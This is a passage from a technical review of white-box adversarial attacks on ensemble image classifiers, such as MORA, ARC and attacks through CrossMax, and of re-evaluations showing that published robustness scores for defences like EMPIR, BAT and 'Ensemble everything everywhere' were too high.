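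A BPDA step takes as much compute as a step on the softened vote, though *Obfuscated Gradients* warns that BPDA often needs more steps because each one is slightly inaccurate. BPDA also shares the softened vote's weakness against stubborn members, and it works poorly with attacks that use the value of the loss as well as its gradient. The real vote counts stay constant until a member flips, so APGD would keep halving its step size even while the margins fell steadily. FAB uses both the gap between two scores and the gradient of that gap, but under BPDA these come from different functions. Plain PGD with a fixed step size has neither problem.

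### Three attacks that work member by member

In 2020 Devvrit and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically studied white-box attacks on majority votes, and they proposed three. Each can use an existing attack as a component.

The weakest-member attack pushes on one member at a time:

1. Run all members. If the vote is already wrong, stop.
2. Among the members that are still right, find the one with the lowest probability for the true class.
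3. Take one small attack step against that member alone, clip the image to the limit, and go back to step 1.

Each step needs a forward pass through every member but a backward pass through only one, so this attack uses the least compute per step of any in this section. The published pseudocode calls the underlying attack one step at a time. That suits PGD, which keeps no state between steps, but APGD carries over a step size and momentum, so an implementer has to decide whether to store these separately for each member. Devvrit and colleagues ran the method with PGD, FAB and a version of AutoAttack that left out FAB and Square, because those two had fooled the ensemble on only one more image in a sample of 1,000.

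The attack can choose the wrong member. Suppose one member gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the most likely other class 0.10, while another member gives them 0.52 and 0.47. The second member is close to flipping, but the attack targets the first because its true-class probability is lower. Ranking members by margin, the difference between the two probabilities, would avoid this mistake.

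It can also get stuck in a cycle. Suppose two members both have a margin of 0.4, the third is far from its boundary, and every step that lowers one of the first two margins by 0.3 raises the other by 0.3. Two steps against member 1 bring the margins to −0.2 and 1.0. Member 1 is now wrong, so the next step targets member 2, which lowers its margin to 0.7 but raises member 1's back to 0.1. The steps then alternate between the two members until the budget runs out, and the vote never fails.

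A summed-objective attack may escape this loop. It computes the attack's loss separately for each member, adds the losses, and runs PGD on the total. In the example, the parts of the gradient on which the two members disagree cancel out, leaving the pixel changes that raise both members' losses. This attack takes as much compute as the logit-sum attack.

With cross-entropy, summing the members' losses is worse than computing one loss on the sum of their logits. Each member's gradient is weighted by one minus its true-class probability, which is close to 1 for a member that is badly wrong. Devvrit and colleagues instead summed C&W losses with $\kappa = 0$, each of which becomes constant as soon as its member is wrong. The table compares the weights for margins of +1, +1 and −5, as rounded shares of the total.

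| Attack | Member 1 (+1) | Member 2 (+1) | Member 3 (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit sum | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability averaging | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Softened vote, $T = 0.1$ | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Weakest member (tie, so either one) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Summed cross-entropy | 18% | 18% | 65% |
| Summed C&W, $\kappa = 0$ | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Summed cross-entropy spends about two thirds of its push on the one member that needs no more pushing.

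Even with the right loss, the summed attack works against every member that is still right, including ones the attacker could afford to leave alone. If one of three members is very robust, its gradient distorts every step although the other two would be enough. The subset attack removes this distraction. The attacker picks a group of members just large enough to swing the vote, runs the summed attack on that group only, and repeats this for every possible group. With three members there are three pairs. The number of groups grows quickly:

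| Members | Group size | Groups | Member gradients per step, all groups | Same for one summed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 35 | 140 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 126 | 630 | 9 |

For nine members, the full attack takes 70 times as much computation as a single summed attack, although the evaluator can stop working on an image as soon as one group succeeds. For the 72 members of the ATHENA defence, there would be about $4 \times 10^{20}$ groups to attack.

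Devvrit and colleagues set the group size at $n/2$, rounded up. With an even number of members, this is exactly half, so fooling the group produces a tie at best, and the attack's success depends on the tie rule. The true class can also win if the fooled members vote for different wrong classes. An attacker can prevent this by pushing the whole group towards one chosen class and trying all nine wrong classes in turn, which multiplies the computation by a further factor of nine.

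### MORA: weights from the vote itself

MORA, the model-reweighing attack by Yu and colleagues, replaces these fixed rules. It sets each member's weight to the rate at which the ensemble's margin would change if that member's margin changed.

The real vote gives a rate of zero, so the derivation starts from the softened vote. Let $s_y$ and $s_r$ be a member's softened votes for the true class and for its strongest rival. The ensemble's margin is the average of $s_y - s_r$ over the $n$ members. Now lower the rival's logit in one member by a tiny amount $h$, which raises that member's margin by $h$. By the usual rule for differentiating a softmax,

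$$\Delta s_y = \frac{s_y s_r}{T}\,h, \qquad \Delta s_r = -\frac{s_r(1 - s_r)}{T}\,h.$$

Subtracting the second from the first, and dividing by $n$ and $h$, gives the rate. MORA multiplies it by an indicator that switches the member off once it is wrong:

$$\lambda_i = \mathbf{1}\{m_i > 0\}\cdot\frac{s_r\,(1 + s_y - s_r)}{nT}.$$

The published formula is for lowering the rival class's logit. Raising the true class's logit instead would give a numerator of $s_y(1 - s_y + s_r)$, which equals the published one when there are only two classes and differs otherwise.

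Here is the calculation for three members, two classes and $T = 0.1$:

| | Margin | $s_y$ | $s_r$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Member 3 | −0.2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0 |

Member 3 is already wrong, so the attacker needs to fool only one more member, and the formula puts 30 times as much weight on member 1 as on member 2. The plain softened vote lacks the indicator, so it would have given member 3 a weight of 0.70, about a third of the total, and kept pushing on it.

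The weights then go into a loss with two parts. One is the weighted sum of the members' logits, and the other is the ensemble's own output $z_E$:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\Big(\beta\, N\big(\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i z_i\big) + (1-\beta)\, N(z_E),\; y\Big), \qquad N(z) = \mathbf{1}\{z_y > z_r\}\,\frac{z}{z_y - z_r}.$$

The function $N$ rescales a set of scores so that the true class leads its strongest rival by exactly 1. In the example, the weighted lead is $1.31 \times 0.1 + 0.044 \times 0.5 = 0.153$, and $N$ rescales it to 1. At a lead of 1, the cross-entropy has a usable gradient, however confident the networks are. The software must treat the denominator and the weights $\lambda_i$ as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the lead would be 1 for every image, and the gradient would not show how to reduce it. If one of the two parts is already wrong, its indicator sets that part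 to zero, leaving only the other part.

The full attack runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the limit $\epsilon$.
2. Run all members, and stop if the ensemble is wrong.
3. Compute the weights, the loss and the sign of its gradient.
4. Move by a step of size $\epsilon(1 + \cos(\pi t/I))$, where $t$ counts the steps taken so far and $I$ is the total. The size falls from $2\epsilon$ almost to zero. The move also has a momentum term, as in APGD.
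5. Clip the image to the limit and go back to step 2.

Yu and colleagues run 100 steps for each of five values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1, or up to 500 steps per image. A stronger version adds 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes, for about 1,400 in total. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, the 500-step version took between 2 and 62 minutes for the CIFAR-10 test set. Most of this range comes from early stopping. The attack took 61.9 minutes on one eight-member ensemble but 6.5 minutes on another, where it succeeded on most images almost at once.

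The paper also added the components one at a time. For voting ensembles, adding the rescaling $N$ without the reweighting made the attack weaker on nine of the twelve ensembles. Then adding the reweighting made it stronger on eleven of the twelve. So an evaluator who uses only the rescaling against a voting ensemble could weaken the attack.

MORA shares some weaknesses with the simpler methods. It concentrates on the member nearest its boundary, so a member that stays near its boundary but is hard to fool can get almost all of the weight. A member that is already wrong has no weight, so a step against the others can make it correct again. Its weight then becomes large again, and the attack may alternate between members as the weakest-member attack does. At $T = 0.1$, a member with a lead of much more than 10 gets a weight that rounds to zero.

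The main text uses a temperature of 0.1 throughout, but the appendix gives 10 for voting ensembles. Under the paper's formula, which divides the logits by the temperature, 0.1 is close to a real vote and 10 is close to a logit sum. The two settings would be equivalent if the code multiplies the logits by 10 instead of dividing them by 0.1. The paper does not say whether it does, so anyone reproducing the attack would need to check the released code first.

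### Attacks on a pool of models

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to pools of separate models. It studies how many different altered inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool. Its algorithm attacks all the models jointly, sets aside the ones that the first altered input fools, and then attacks the rest with a new altered version of the same original. If a joint attack fools none of them, the algorithm attacks a single model instead.

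Like MORA, this procedure stops targeting models that are already wrong. But the members of a voting ensemble all receive the same image, so the procedure doesn't attack the vote. If five images each fool a different one of five members, the ensemble still classifies every image correctly, 4 votes to 1. To fool the vote, a single image would have to fool more than half the members.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 varied classifiers of handwritten digits and trained them further on labels from a single teacher network. Fooling 85% of the pool then took substantially fewer different inputs, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed. Members can therefore come to share weaknesses without appearing weaker when tested individually. An evaluator who attacks each member separately and tests the resulting images on the vote could miss these shared weaknesses,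 and needs a joint attack to find them.

### Members drawn at random

Against ensembles that draw their members at random, the usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging of gradients that AutoAttack also uses on random models:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} \nabla_x L_{r_j}(x).$$

Here $r$ stands for the random choice, and $R$ is the number of draws. For a majority vote EOT is useless on its own, because the average of 20 zero gradients is zero. The attacker has to put a surrogate inside the average:

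1. Draw a set of members, as the defence would.
2. Replace their vote with a softened vote or another surrogate, and compute its gradient.
3. Repeat this $R$ times without moving the image, and average the gradients.
4. Take one PGD step, and start again with new draws.

With 20 draws of three members and 100 steps, that makes 6,000 member gradients per image, compared with 300 for a fixed ensemble.

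The number of draws matters because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, a single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 81%, and averaging 100 draws raises it to 98%.

The attacker can sometimes avoid sampling. If a defence picks three members from a pool of ten with equal probability, and the attacker's loss is a sum over members, then the expected loss is three tenths of the sum over the whole pool. Computing its gradient exactly takes ten member gradients, whereas estimating it from 20 draws takes 60 and still leaves some sampling error. This shortcut doesn't work if the defence also adds fresh noise to the image, or if the loss combines the members in a more complicated way.

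The attack has to average over the defence's randomness at every step. Tramèr and colleagues found two evaluations that did not. The paper on Mixup Inference, a defence that blends the input with random other images, averaged the finished results of several attacks that had each failed. The paper on ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, restarted its attack several times but used only one noisy gradient per step in each run. Both attacks became much stronger once Tramèr's group accounted for the randomness at each step, using 40 gradients per step for ME-Net.

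When the same group attacked a detector of adversarial examples that relies on random noise, they found that averaging over draws cannot fix an unsuitable loss. For a random ensemble, the logit sum is again the risky choice. Suppose one draw in four gives a summed margin of −20 and the other three give +5. The average is −1.25, so the surrogate misclassifies the input, but if the votes follow the sums, the defence still returns the right label three times out of four. A softened vote at low temperature limits how much any single draw can contribute. In this example, it would keep the average on the side of the true class, so one bad draw in four would not count as a successful attack.

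## How far have published scores for ensemble defences been wrong?

Evaluators have run attacks like those in the previous section on several published ensembles, and the measured robust accuracy of most fell by tens of percentage points. The old and new scores are both upper bounds on robust accuracy, so each old score was too high by at least the size of the drop.

### Three ensembles broken in 2020

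In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, three of them ensembles, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Almost all of the original papers had included some kind of adaptive attack. All but one of the teams behind the defences agreed that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

Verma and Swami built one such ensemble in 2019 using error-correcting output codes, a method from the early 1990s. Each class gets a string of bits, or codeword, and each member learns to predict one bit, separating the classes that have a 1 in that position from those that have a 0. The ensemble joins the predicted bits into a string and returns the class with the nearest codeword. If every pair of codewords differs in at least eight positions, the ensemble still returns the right class when up to three members are wrong. A majority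 vote also tolerates errors, but here each member learns a different task, which Verma and Swami hoped would make it hard to fool many members with one change to the input.

Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.031 (8/255) on a scale from 0 to 1. They also reported nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5, a sign that the attack was too weak. A change of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right on more than 10% of them. Verma and Swami took the fall in accuracy at larger limits as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because accuracy should have reached its minimum long before 0.5.

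The cause was a numerically very unstable loss computation in the code. It squeezed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, took the logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm. Tramèr's group removed the sigmoids and the extra logarithm and attacked the raw outputs with the C&W loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then reduced it to under 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, and counting an attack as successful if it fooled the ensemble at any of the 100 steps.

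Pang and colleagues also published their defence in 2019. It averages the members' probabilities, and its training rewards members for spreading their remaining probability over different wrong classes. This design should not hide the gradient. The paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.01, but its PGD attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. Ten steps in the same direction move a pixel value by exactly the limit, but a value that starts at the wrong edge of the allowed range needs twenty to reach the other edge.

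Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Tripling the step size removed 22 of the 48 points without extra computation. Running PGD for more than 250 steps removed no more, so it had converged, and the remaining images required a different kind of search. Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

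Readers could have spotted two oddities in the original results. PGD was less effective than a nearly identical attack that starts from the unaltered image, and at a perturbation limit of 0.02 the ensemble scored 30.4%, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained network.

EMPIR, which has two low-precision members, is the only plain majority vote of the three defences. Sen and colleagues reported 13.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.1 after 40 steps of PGD. The previous section's attack on the members' averaged probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at a limit of 0.031.

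The two EMPIR scores are for different limits, but they can still be compared because any adversarial example within 0.031 is also within 0.1. Accuracy at 0.1 can therefore be no higher than the 1.5% found at 0.031. The published score was at least 12 points too high, an error by a factor of nine.

### ARC and randomised ensembles, 2022

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues used game theory to argue that drawing a classifier at random can outperform any fixed classifier. They proposed boosted adversarial training (BAT) to build such an ensemble. In a two-network ensemble, the first network gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on adversarial examples made against the first. The defence then draws one of the two at random for each query. An image's score is the total probability of drawing a network that labels it correctly.

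Pinot and colleagues reported a gain of about 15 points over a single adversarially trained network. They used an adaptive attack, PGD on the exact expected loss rather than a sampled estimate. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this attack can still miss adversarial examples that are easy to find.

Suppose an ensemble picks one of two classifiers at random, each half the time. An attacker can move the image a total distance of at most 1. Moving it at least 0.8 to the right fools classifier A, and moving it at least 0.8 up fools classifier B. Moving it straight right therefore fools A and halves the accuracy. But if the attack uses a loss that weights both classifiers equally, the gradient points diagonally. At distance 1, the image has then moved only 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither classifier. The measured accuracy is 100%,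 when the correct figure is 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that PGD on the expected loss has this fault for linear classifiers. Their own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), handles the members one after another:

1. Sort the members by their probability of being drawn, most likely first.
2. Approximate the current member's scores by straight lines, and find the nearest decision boundary and the direction towards it.
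3. Add a push in that direction to the changes already chosen in this round. If the boundary lies within one step, make the push large enough to cross it.
4. Run all members on the result, and keep the change only if the expected accuracy has not risen.
5. After the last member, clip the image to the limit and start the next round.

In the example, ARC moves right and fools A, which brings the accuracy to 50%. It then tries to fool B as well, but this makes A correct again, so the accuracy falls no further. ARC differs from PGD mainly in step 4, which uses the accuracy itself instead of a loss. For linear classifiers with two classes, ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists and all members classify the original input correctly, though it may not find the best one. The proof does not cover neural networks.

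Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT pairs of five architectures on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at 8/255:

| Network | Single network, PGD | BAT pair, PGD on expected loss | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Under ARC, every pair did worse than its first member alone. The same happened on three other datasets, including ImageNet, where the single network kept 24.3% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255 and the pair kept 19.5%.

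Simple arithmetic would have shown that the higher scores were too high, without any new attack. The best pairs drew their first member about 90% of the time. An attacker can ignore the second member and run ordinary PGD on the first, which leaves it right on 45.7% of images in the ResNet-20 case. Even if the second member were then right on every image, the pair's accuracy would be only 0.9 × 45.7 + 0.1 × 100, or 51.1%. PGD on the expected loss had left 61.1%, so it was weaker than an attack on one member. The same calculation gives a limit below each of the five scores. If the second member were always wrong, the pair would keep 0.9 × 45.7, or 41.1%, which is close to what ARC found, so the second network added almost nothing.

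Adding a random start and restarts did not make the PGD attack stronger. The ResNet-20 pair's accuracy was 61.1% under the basic attack, 62.8% with a random start and 63.0% with ten restarts. Restarts keep the image with the highest expected loss, and here a higher loss went with slightly fewer errors. An evaluator could easily have taken the steady score under ten restarts as a sign of robustness.

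Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a randomised ensemble from three DVERGE networks, drawn with equal probability. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the others, but failed completely on examples made against itself. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.9% under ARC. So members can resist each other's adversarial examples and still be fooled by a single change chosen against all of them.

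That last score, 14.9%, is the average share of the three networks that are right, so it also limits the accuracy of a majority vote among them. If at least two of the three are right on a share $q$ of the images, the average is at least $2q/3$, so $q$ is at most 22.3%. Leaving ties aside, ARC's images would therefore reduce the vote's accuracy to 22.3% or less, although they were not designed to attack a vote.

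### Output codes with independent members, 2023

Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested output codes again in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. Verma and Swami's ensemble members had shared most of their layers in groups of four to save computation, and Philippon and Gagné suspected that members with shared layers also share weaknesses. They compared 16-bit ensembles with different amounts of sharing on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 0.031, using several variants of 200-step PGD modelled on the attacks from 2020. Under the most successful variant, accuracy was 1.4% when groups of four members shared layers, 7.1% when pairs did, and 26.4% when every member was independent. The accuracy of an ensemble of 16 ordinary networks with averaged probabilities fell to about zero.

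Longer codes did not improve robustness. With independent members, codes of 16, 32 and 64 bits can correct 3, 7 and 15 wrong members, yet the best L-infinity attacks reduced accuracy to 26.4%, 25.0% and 23.6% respectively. Philippon and Gagné suggest that the members of the longer codes learned tasks that were more alike, so more of them failed together.

Here too, the scores depended heavily on the choice of attack. A 64-bit ensemble with layers shared in groups of four kept 34.1% accuracy under plain PGD, but only 5.6% when PGD used the C&W loss and returned the last successful image instead of the final one. Under plain PGD, this ensemble scored well above the 16-bit one with layers shared in pairs (34.1% against 18.6%), but under the most successful attack on each, it scored slightly lower (5.6% against 7.1%).

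Philippon and Gagné then added adversarial training. When the training examples are made against the whole ensemble, most members learn little, because four wrong members are enough to fool a 16-bit code and the examples may not be adversarial for the rest. Making separate examples for each member gave 41.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 34.2% for examples made against the ensemble, with about the same accuracy on unaltered images.

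This evaluation is more careful than Verma and Swami's, and the accuracy of all the ensembles fell to about zero by a limit of 0.08, as it should. The 26.4% is still an upper bound measured by the defence's own inventors. Their attacks were untargeted, whereas Tramèr's group needed nine target classes and five starts per class to reduce the original ensemble's accuracy from just under 20% to under 5%. The ensemble of 16 adversarially trained members scored 41.6%, which is no better than the 44% that the single network from Mądry's group kept under AutoAttack, though the architectures and attacks differ.

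### "Ensemble everything everywhere", 2024

The most ambitious claim of this kind came in August 2024, when *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported results without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best RobustBench scores at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%, both from adversarially trained models.

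The defence makes a single network behave like an ensemble. It copies the image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. It adds noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour to the copies, and stacks them into one input with twelve channels instead of three. A small linear classifier on each intermediate layer turns that layer's activity into logits, so each layer acts as a member of the ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this a self-ensemble, and they got their highest scores by combining three of them.

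The case for treating layers as ensemble members rests on an experiment with a 152-layer network. An attack on the network's final output changed the predictions of only the last few layers, while most layers still favoured the original class. This result holds for attacks on the final output, but a white-box attacker can target all the layers at once. The DVERGE networks had the same property and still failed under ARC.

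### How CrossMax combines the members

Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted a rule that no single overconfident member could dominate. They took the idea from Vickrey auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid does not set the price. Their rule, CrossMax, takes every member's logits and does three things:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit. Its favourite class now has a score of 0 and all others are negative.
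2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member gives it. Every class now has at least one 0.
3. For each class, take the median over the members, and return the class with the highest median.

Here is an example with three members. Each cell lists the true class, a rival and a third class, in that order.

| | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 6, 5, 1 | 0, −1, −5 | 0, 0, −1 |
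| Member 2 | 7, 4, 3 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Member 3 | 9, 5, 2 | 0, −4, −7 | 0, −3, −3 |
| Median | | | 0, −2, −1 |

The true class wins with a score of 0. If more than half of the members favour a class, more than half of its scores are 0 after step 1. Step 2 doesn't change them, so the median is 0, and no score can be higher. Apart from exact ties, CrossMax with a median therefore returns the same label as a plain vote whenever a class has a majority.

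It also shares part of the vote's gradient problem. While the true class has its majority, its score is exactly 0 and its gradient is zero, so an attack has no gradient to follow to lower it. The rivals' scores have gradients, but these can mislead the attack. The rival's score of −2 is member 2's gap of −3 minus member 1's gap of −1, so an attack can raise it either by closing member 2's gap, which helps, or by widening member 1's gap, which is counterproductive. If member 1's gap widens from −1 to −2.5, the rival's score rises from −2 to −0.5 and the loss goes up, even though member 1, the member closest to an error, is now further from making one.

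The final scores also point an attack to the wrong target class. All three members score the rival above the third class, but CrossMax scores the third class higher. If the logits are simply averaged instead, the gradient pushes every member away from the true class, and the rival stays ahead of the third class.

For a self-ensemble, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replace the median with the third-highest score, because early layers are less accurate than late ones. In the published algorithm, a class then scores exactly 0 as soon as three layers favour it, so it can tie with a class favoured by thirty. The gradient problem therefore appears with even less agreement among layers.

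They did test which steps mattered, using ten ordinary networks and a limit of 4/255. A plain median kept 4% accuracy, a median after step 1 alone also kept 4%, and the full rule kept 22%, so adding step 2 seemed to gain 18 points. But step 2 doesn't change the label when more than half of the networks agree. Either the gain came from images on which the attack had left no majority, or step 2 had weakened the attack, and it is impossible to tell which from the accuracies alone. A simple test would have been to run the full rule on the images that had fooled the version without step 2.

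### What AutoAttack measured

The defence adds fresh noise to every image, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan used AutoAttack's "rand" version, which they described as the hardest test available. That version has no Square attack, so it relies entirely on gradients through CrossMax. The 72% score on CIFAR-10 comes from only 128 test images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. That is too large to support a rank near the top of a public list.

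For a smaller self-ensemble on CIFAR-10, they report a final score of 64.1%, but the same table lists accuracy after the two attacks as 44.5%. The gap probably arises, again, because AutoAttack checks each altered image only once. The final score comes from feeding the attacked images back to the defence, which draws new noise and often classifies them correctly. This score is the fairer figure because it doesn't count errors that depended on a lucky draw of noise. But the gap of almost 20 points shows that many of AutoAttack's examples worked only some of the time, so an attack that averaged over more noise might have lowered the final score further.

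### The re-evaluation

Three months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (*Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, 2024) attacked the version of the defence that Fort had released as a public demonstration. Under AutoAttack, that version had kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They attacked through the surrogate that replaces CrossMax with a plain average, then added EOT and tuned the attack further.

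The corrected results put accuracy under attack at 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, so the AutoAttack estimates had been at least 51 and 34 points too high. The corrected figures come from 100 images and ten runs. Even if all ten runs used the same images, the sampling error would be about 3 points, which is too small to explain these gaps.

The result also counts against Fort and Lakshminarayanan's proposal, which many readers had found persuasive, that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to humans will also be robust. When they attacked their own model, the changes to the images looked to people like features of the target class rather than noise. Under the stronger attack, a model with this property still classified about one image in nine correctly.

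### The error in the first version, and Fort's reply

The first version of the re-evaluation put the remaining accuracy close to zero. This was partly due to a programming error, which Fort found in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains how the error happened.

The attack ran in up to 20 rounds of PGD. Within each round, the code correctly clipped every pixel value to within 8 of that round's starting image. But each new round started from the previous round's output, so a pixel value of 100 could rise to 108 in round 1, 116 in round 2 and 124 in round 3. When Fort ran the code, the largest changes after the first four rounds were 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5. Twenty rounds could change a pixel value by up to 160, and one of the attacked images in his note has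 a change of 83, which is easy to see.

Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December, and Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The team then repeated the evaluation with the limit in the right place and changed the paper's title to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The correction raised the defence's score by roughly 10 to 15 points. The defence's original evaluation had overstated the score by several times that amount, so the paper's main finding still held.

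Fort, who invented the defence, does not dispute that adaptive attacks hurt it, but he objects that the demonstration model was a weak one. He reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a self-ensemble that uses all 54 layers of the larger network. This is consistent with the 13.6%, because the models differ. In the original paper, a self-ensemble of that larger network scored 46.3%. If the new figure is close to 20%, Fort's own result implies that the published score was about twice as high as it should have been.

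Fort also objects to the 8/255 limit itself. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed an audience two successfully attacked images, both within that limit, and a short list of classes. Most people saw a road where the original was a house, and a mountain where the original was the sea, and the model gave the same answers. He argues that such an attack changes what the picture shows, so the model's answer should not count as an error.

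He may be right about those two images, since CIFAR pictures are tiny and some sit close to the border between two classes. But he chose the images, and a short list of options makes it easier to agree with the model. For his objection to explain the fall from 47.9% to 13.6%, the attack would have to change what people see in about a third of all test images. Two slides at a lecture cannot settle whether it did, but a blind test in which people label a mix of attacked and unaltered images would. The objection also does not support the defence's claimed rank, because competing defences were tested under the same limit of 8/255 and the same objection would apply to their scores.

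As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a further evaluation of this defence, so the best available figures are still 10.9% and 13.6% for the demonstration model and Fort's preliminary figure for the larger one.

### The size of the errors, and who should check the code

The table puts the re-evaluated defences side by side. All results are for CIFAR-10 except the last.

| Defence | How it combines members | Published attack left | Stronger attack left |
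|---|---|---|---|
| Output codes, 2019 | nearest codeword | 57% | under 5% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2019 | probability averaging | 48% | 0% |
| EMPIR, 2020 | majority vote | 13.5% (limit 0.1) | 1.5% (limit 0.031) |
| BAT pair of ResNet-20s | random draw | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CrossMax | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| The same, CIFAR-100 | CrossMax | 47.9% | 13.6% |

These numbers do not show the typical error of an ensemble's score, because evaluators look hardest at defences with surprising results and rarely publish failed attempts to break a defence. Tramèr's group reported every defence they selected, but they chose each one to illustrate an idea.

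Only EMPIR takes a plain majority vote, and the large errors also occur under rules with usable gradients. A score can be false because the gradients are zero or because the attack used only ten short steps of PGD. The BAT pair is the only defence in the table that kept more than 15%, and it did so because of an adversarially trained member that did better alone.

Some of these errors came from ideas and some from code. Verma and Swami's chain of logarithms made their attack fail, and the misplaced limit made the attack by Zhang's group succeed too often. Such errors also affect defences that are not ensembles. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence that a leading security conference accepted although its evaluation code contained a bug. Changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. Peer review had missed the bug,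 as it had missed the problems in the thirteen defences of 2020.

After the correction, Zhang and colleagues began using one script to make and save the adversarial examples and a separate script to check them. The second script has to measure how far each saved image is from the original test image, which the faulty loop never did. This works best if a different person writes the second script, because a bug in a shared function would affect both.

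Saved adversarial images can confirm only that an attack succeeded. To check a high robustness score, people who did not design the defence need to read its code, rerun the attack used to test it and try to build a stronger one.

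## Is a majority vote more robust than averaging?

The ensembles in the previous section differed in training, members and combining rule, so their scores can't isolate the effect of voting. Isolating it requires keeping the members fixed and changing only the rule. Devvrit and colleagues did this in 2020 and concluded that voting is more robust than summing logits. In 2022, Yu and colleagues compared voting with probability averaging when they tested their attack, MORA. Voting scored far higher than averaging under PGD but lower under MORA, the stronger attack.

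### The case for voting

The main ensemble of Devvrit and colleagues has three members, each using a different adversarial training method. The first uses the original method from Mądry's group, which trains on examples made by PGD. The second uses TRADES, whose loss has one term for accuracy on ordinary images and another for robustness. The third uses MART, which builds on TRADES and also takes into account whether the network labels each training image correctly.

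| Classifier | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| PGD-trained member | 46.94% |
| TRADES member | 54.08% |
| MART member | 54.86% |
| Logit sum of all three | 51.9% |
| Majority vote of all three | 57.32% |

The logit sum did about 3 points worse than MART alone, while the vote did about 2.5 points better.

Devvrit and colleagues attribute the difference to overconfidence. A network fooled by an adversarial example often gives the wrong class a very high score. The PGD-trained member pulled the logit sum towards wrong classes in this way, while the other two members were usually still right.

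A majority vote of three also has a guarantee that a logit sum lacks. If no allowed change to an image can fool the first or second member, none can fool the vote, whatever the third member predicts.

There is also a theoretical argument for voting. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies ensembles drawn from a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that perform almost equally well on the same task. It proves that if an attack fools the members independently of each other, the chance that it fools their majority vote falls exponentially with the number of members. For example, if an attack fools each member 30% of the time, it fools a vote of three 21.6% of the time and a vote of nine 9.9% of the time. This only works if the attack fools each member less than half the time. If it fools each member 60% of the time, it fools a vote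 of nine 73% of the time.

The theorem is about attacking a single model with adversarial examples that may or may not fool the others. A white-box attacker looks for one change that fools several members together, so their errors are no longer independent. The paper's second theorem covers correlated members, but the benefit still depends on how weak the correlation is.

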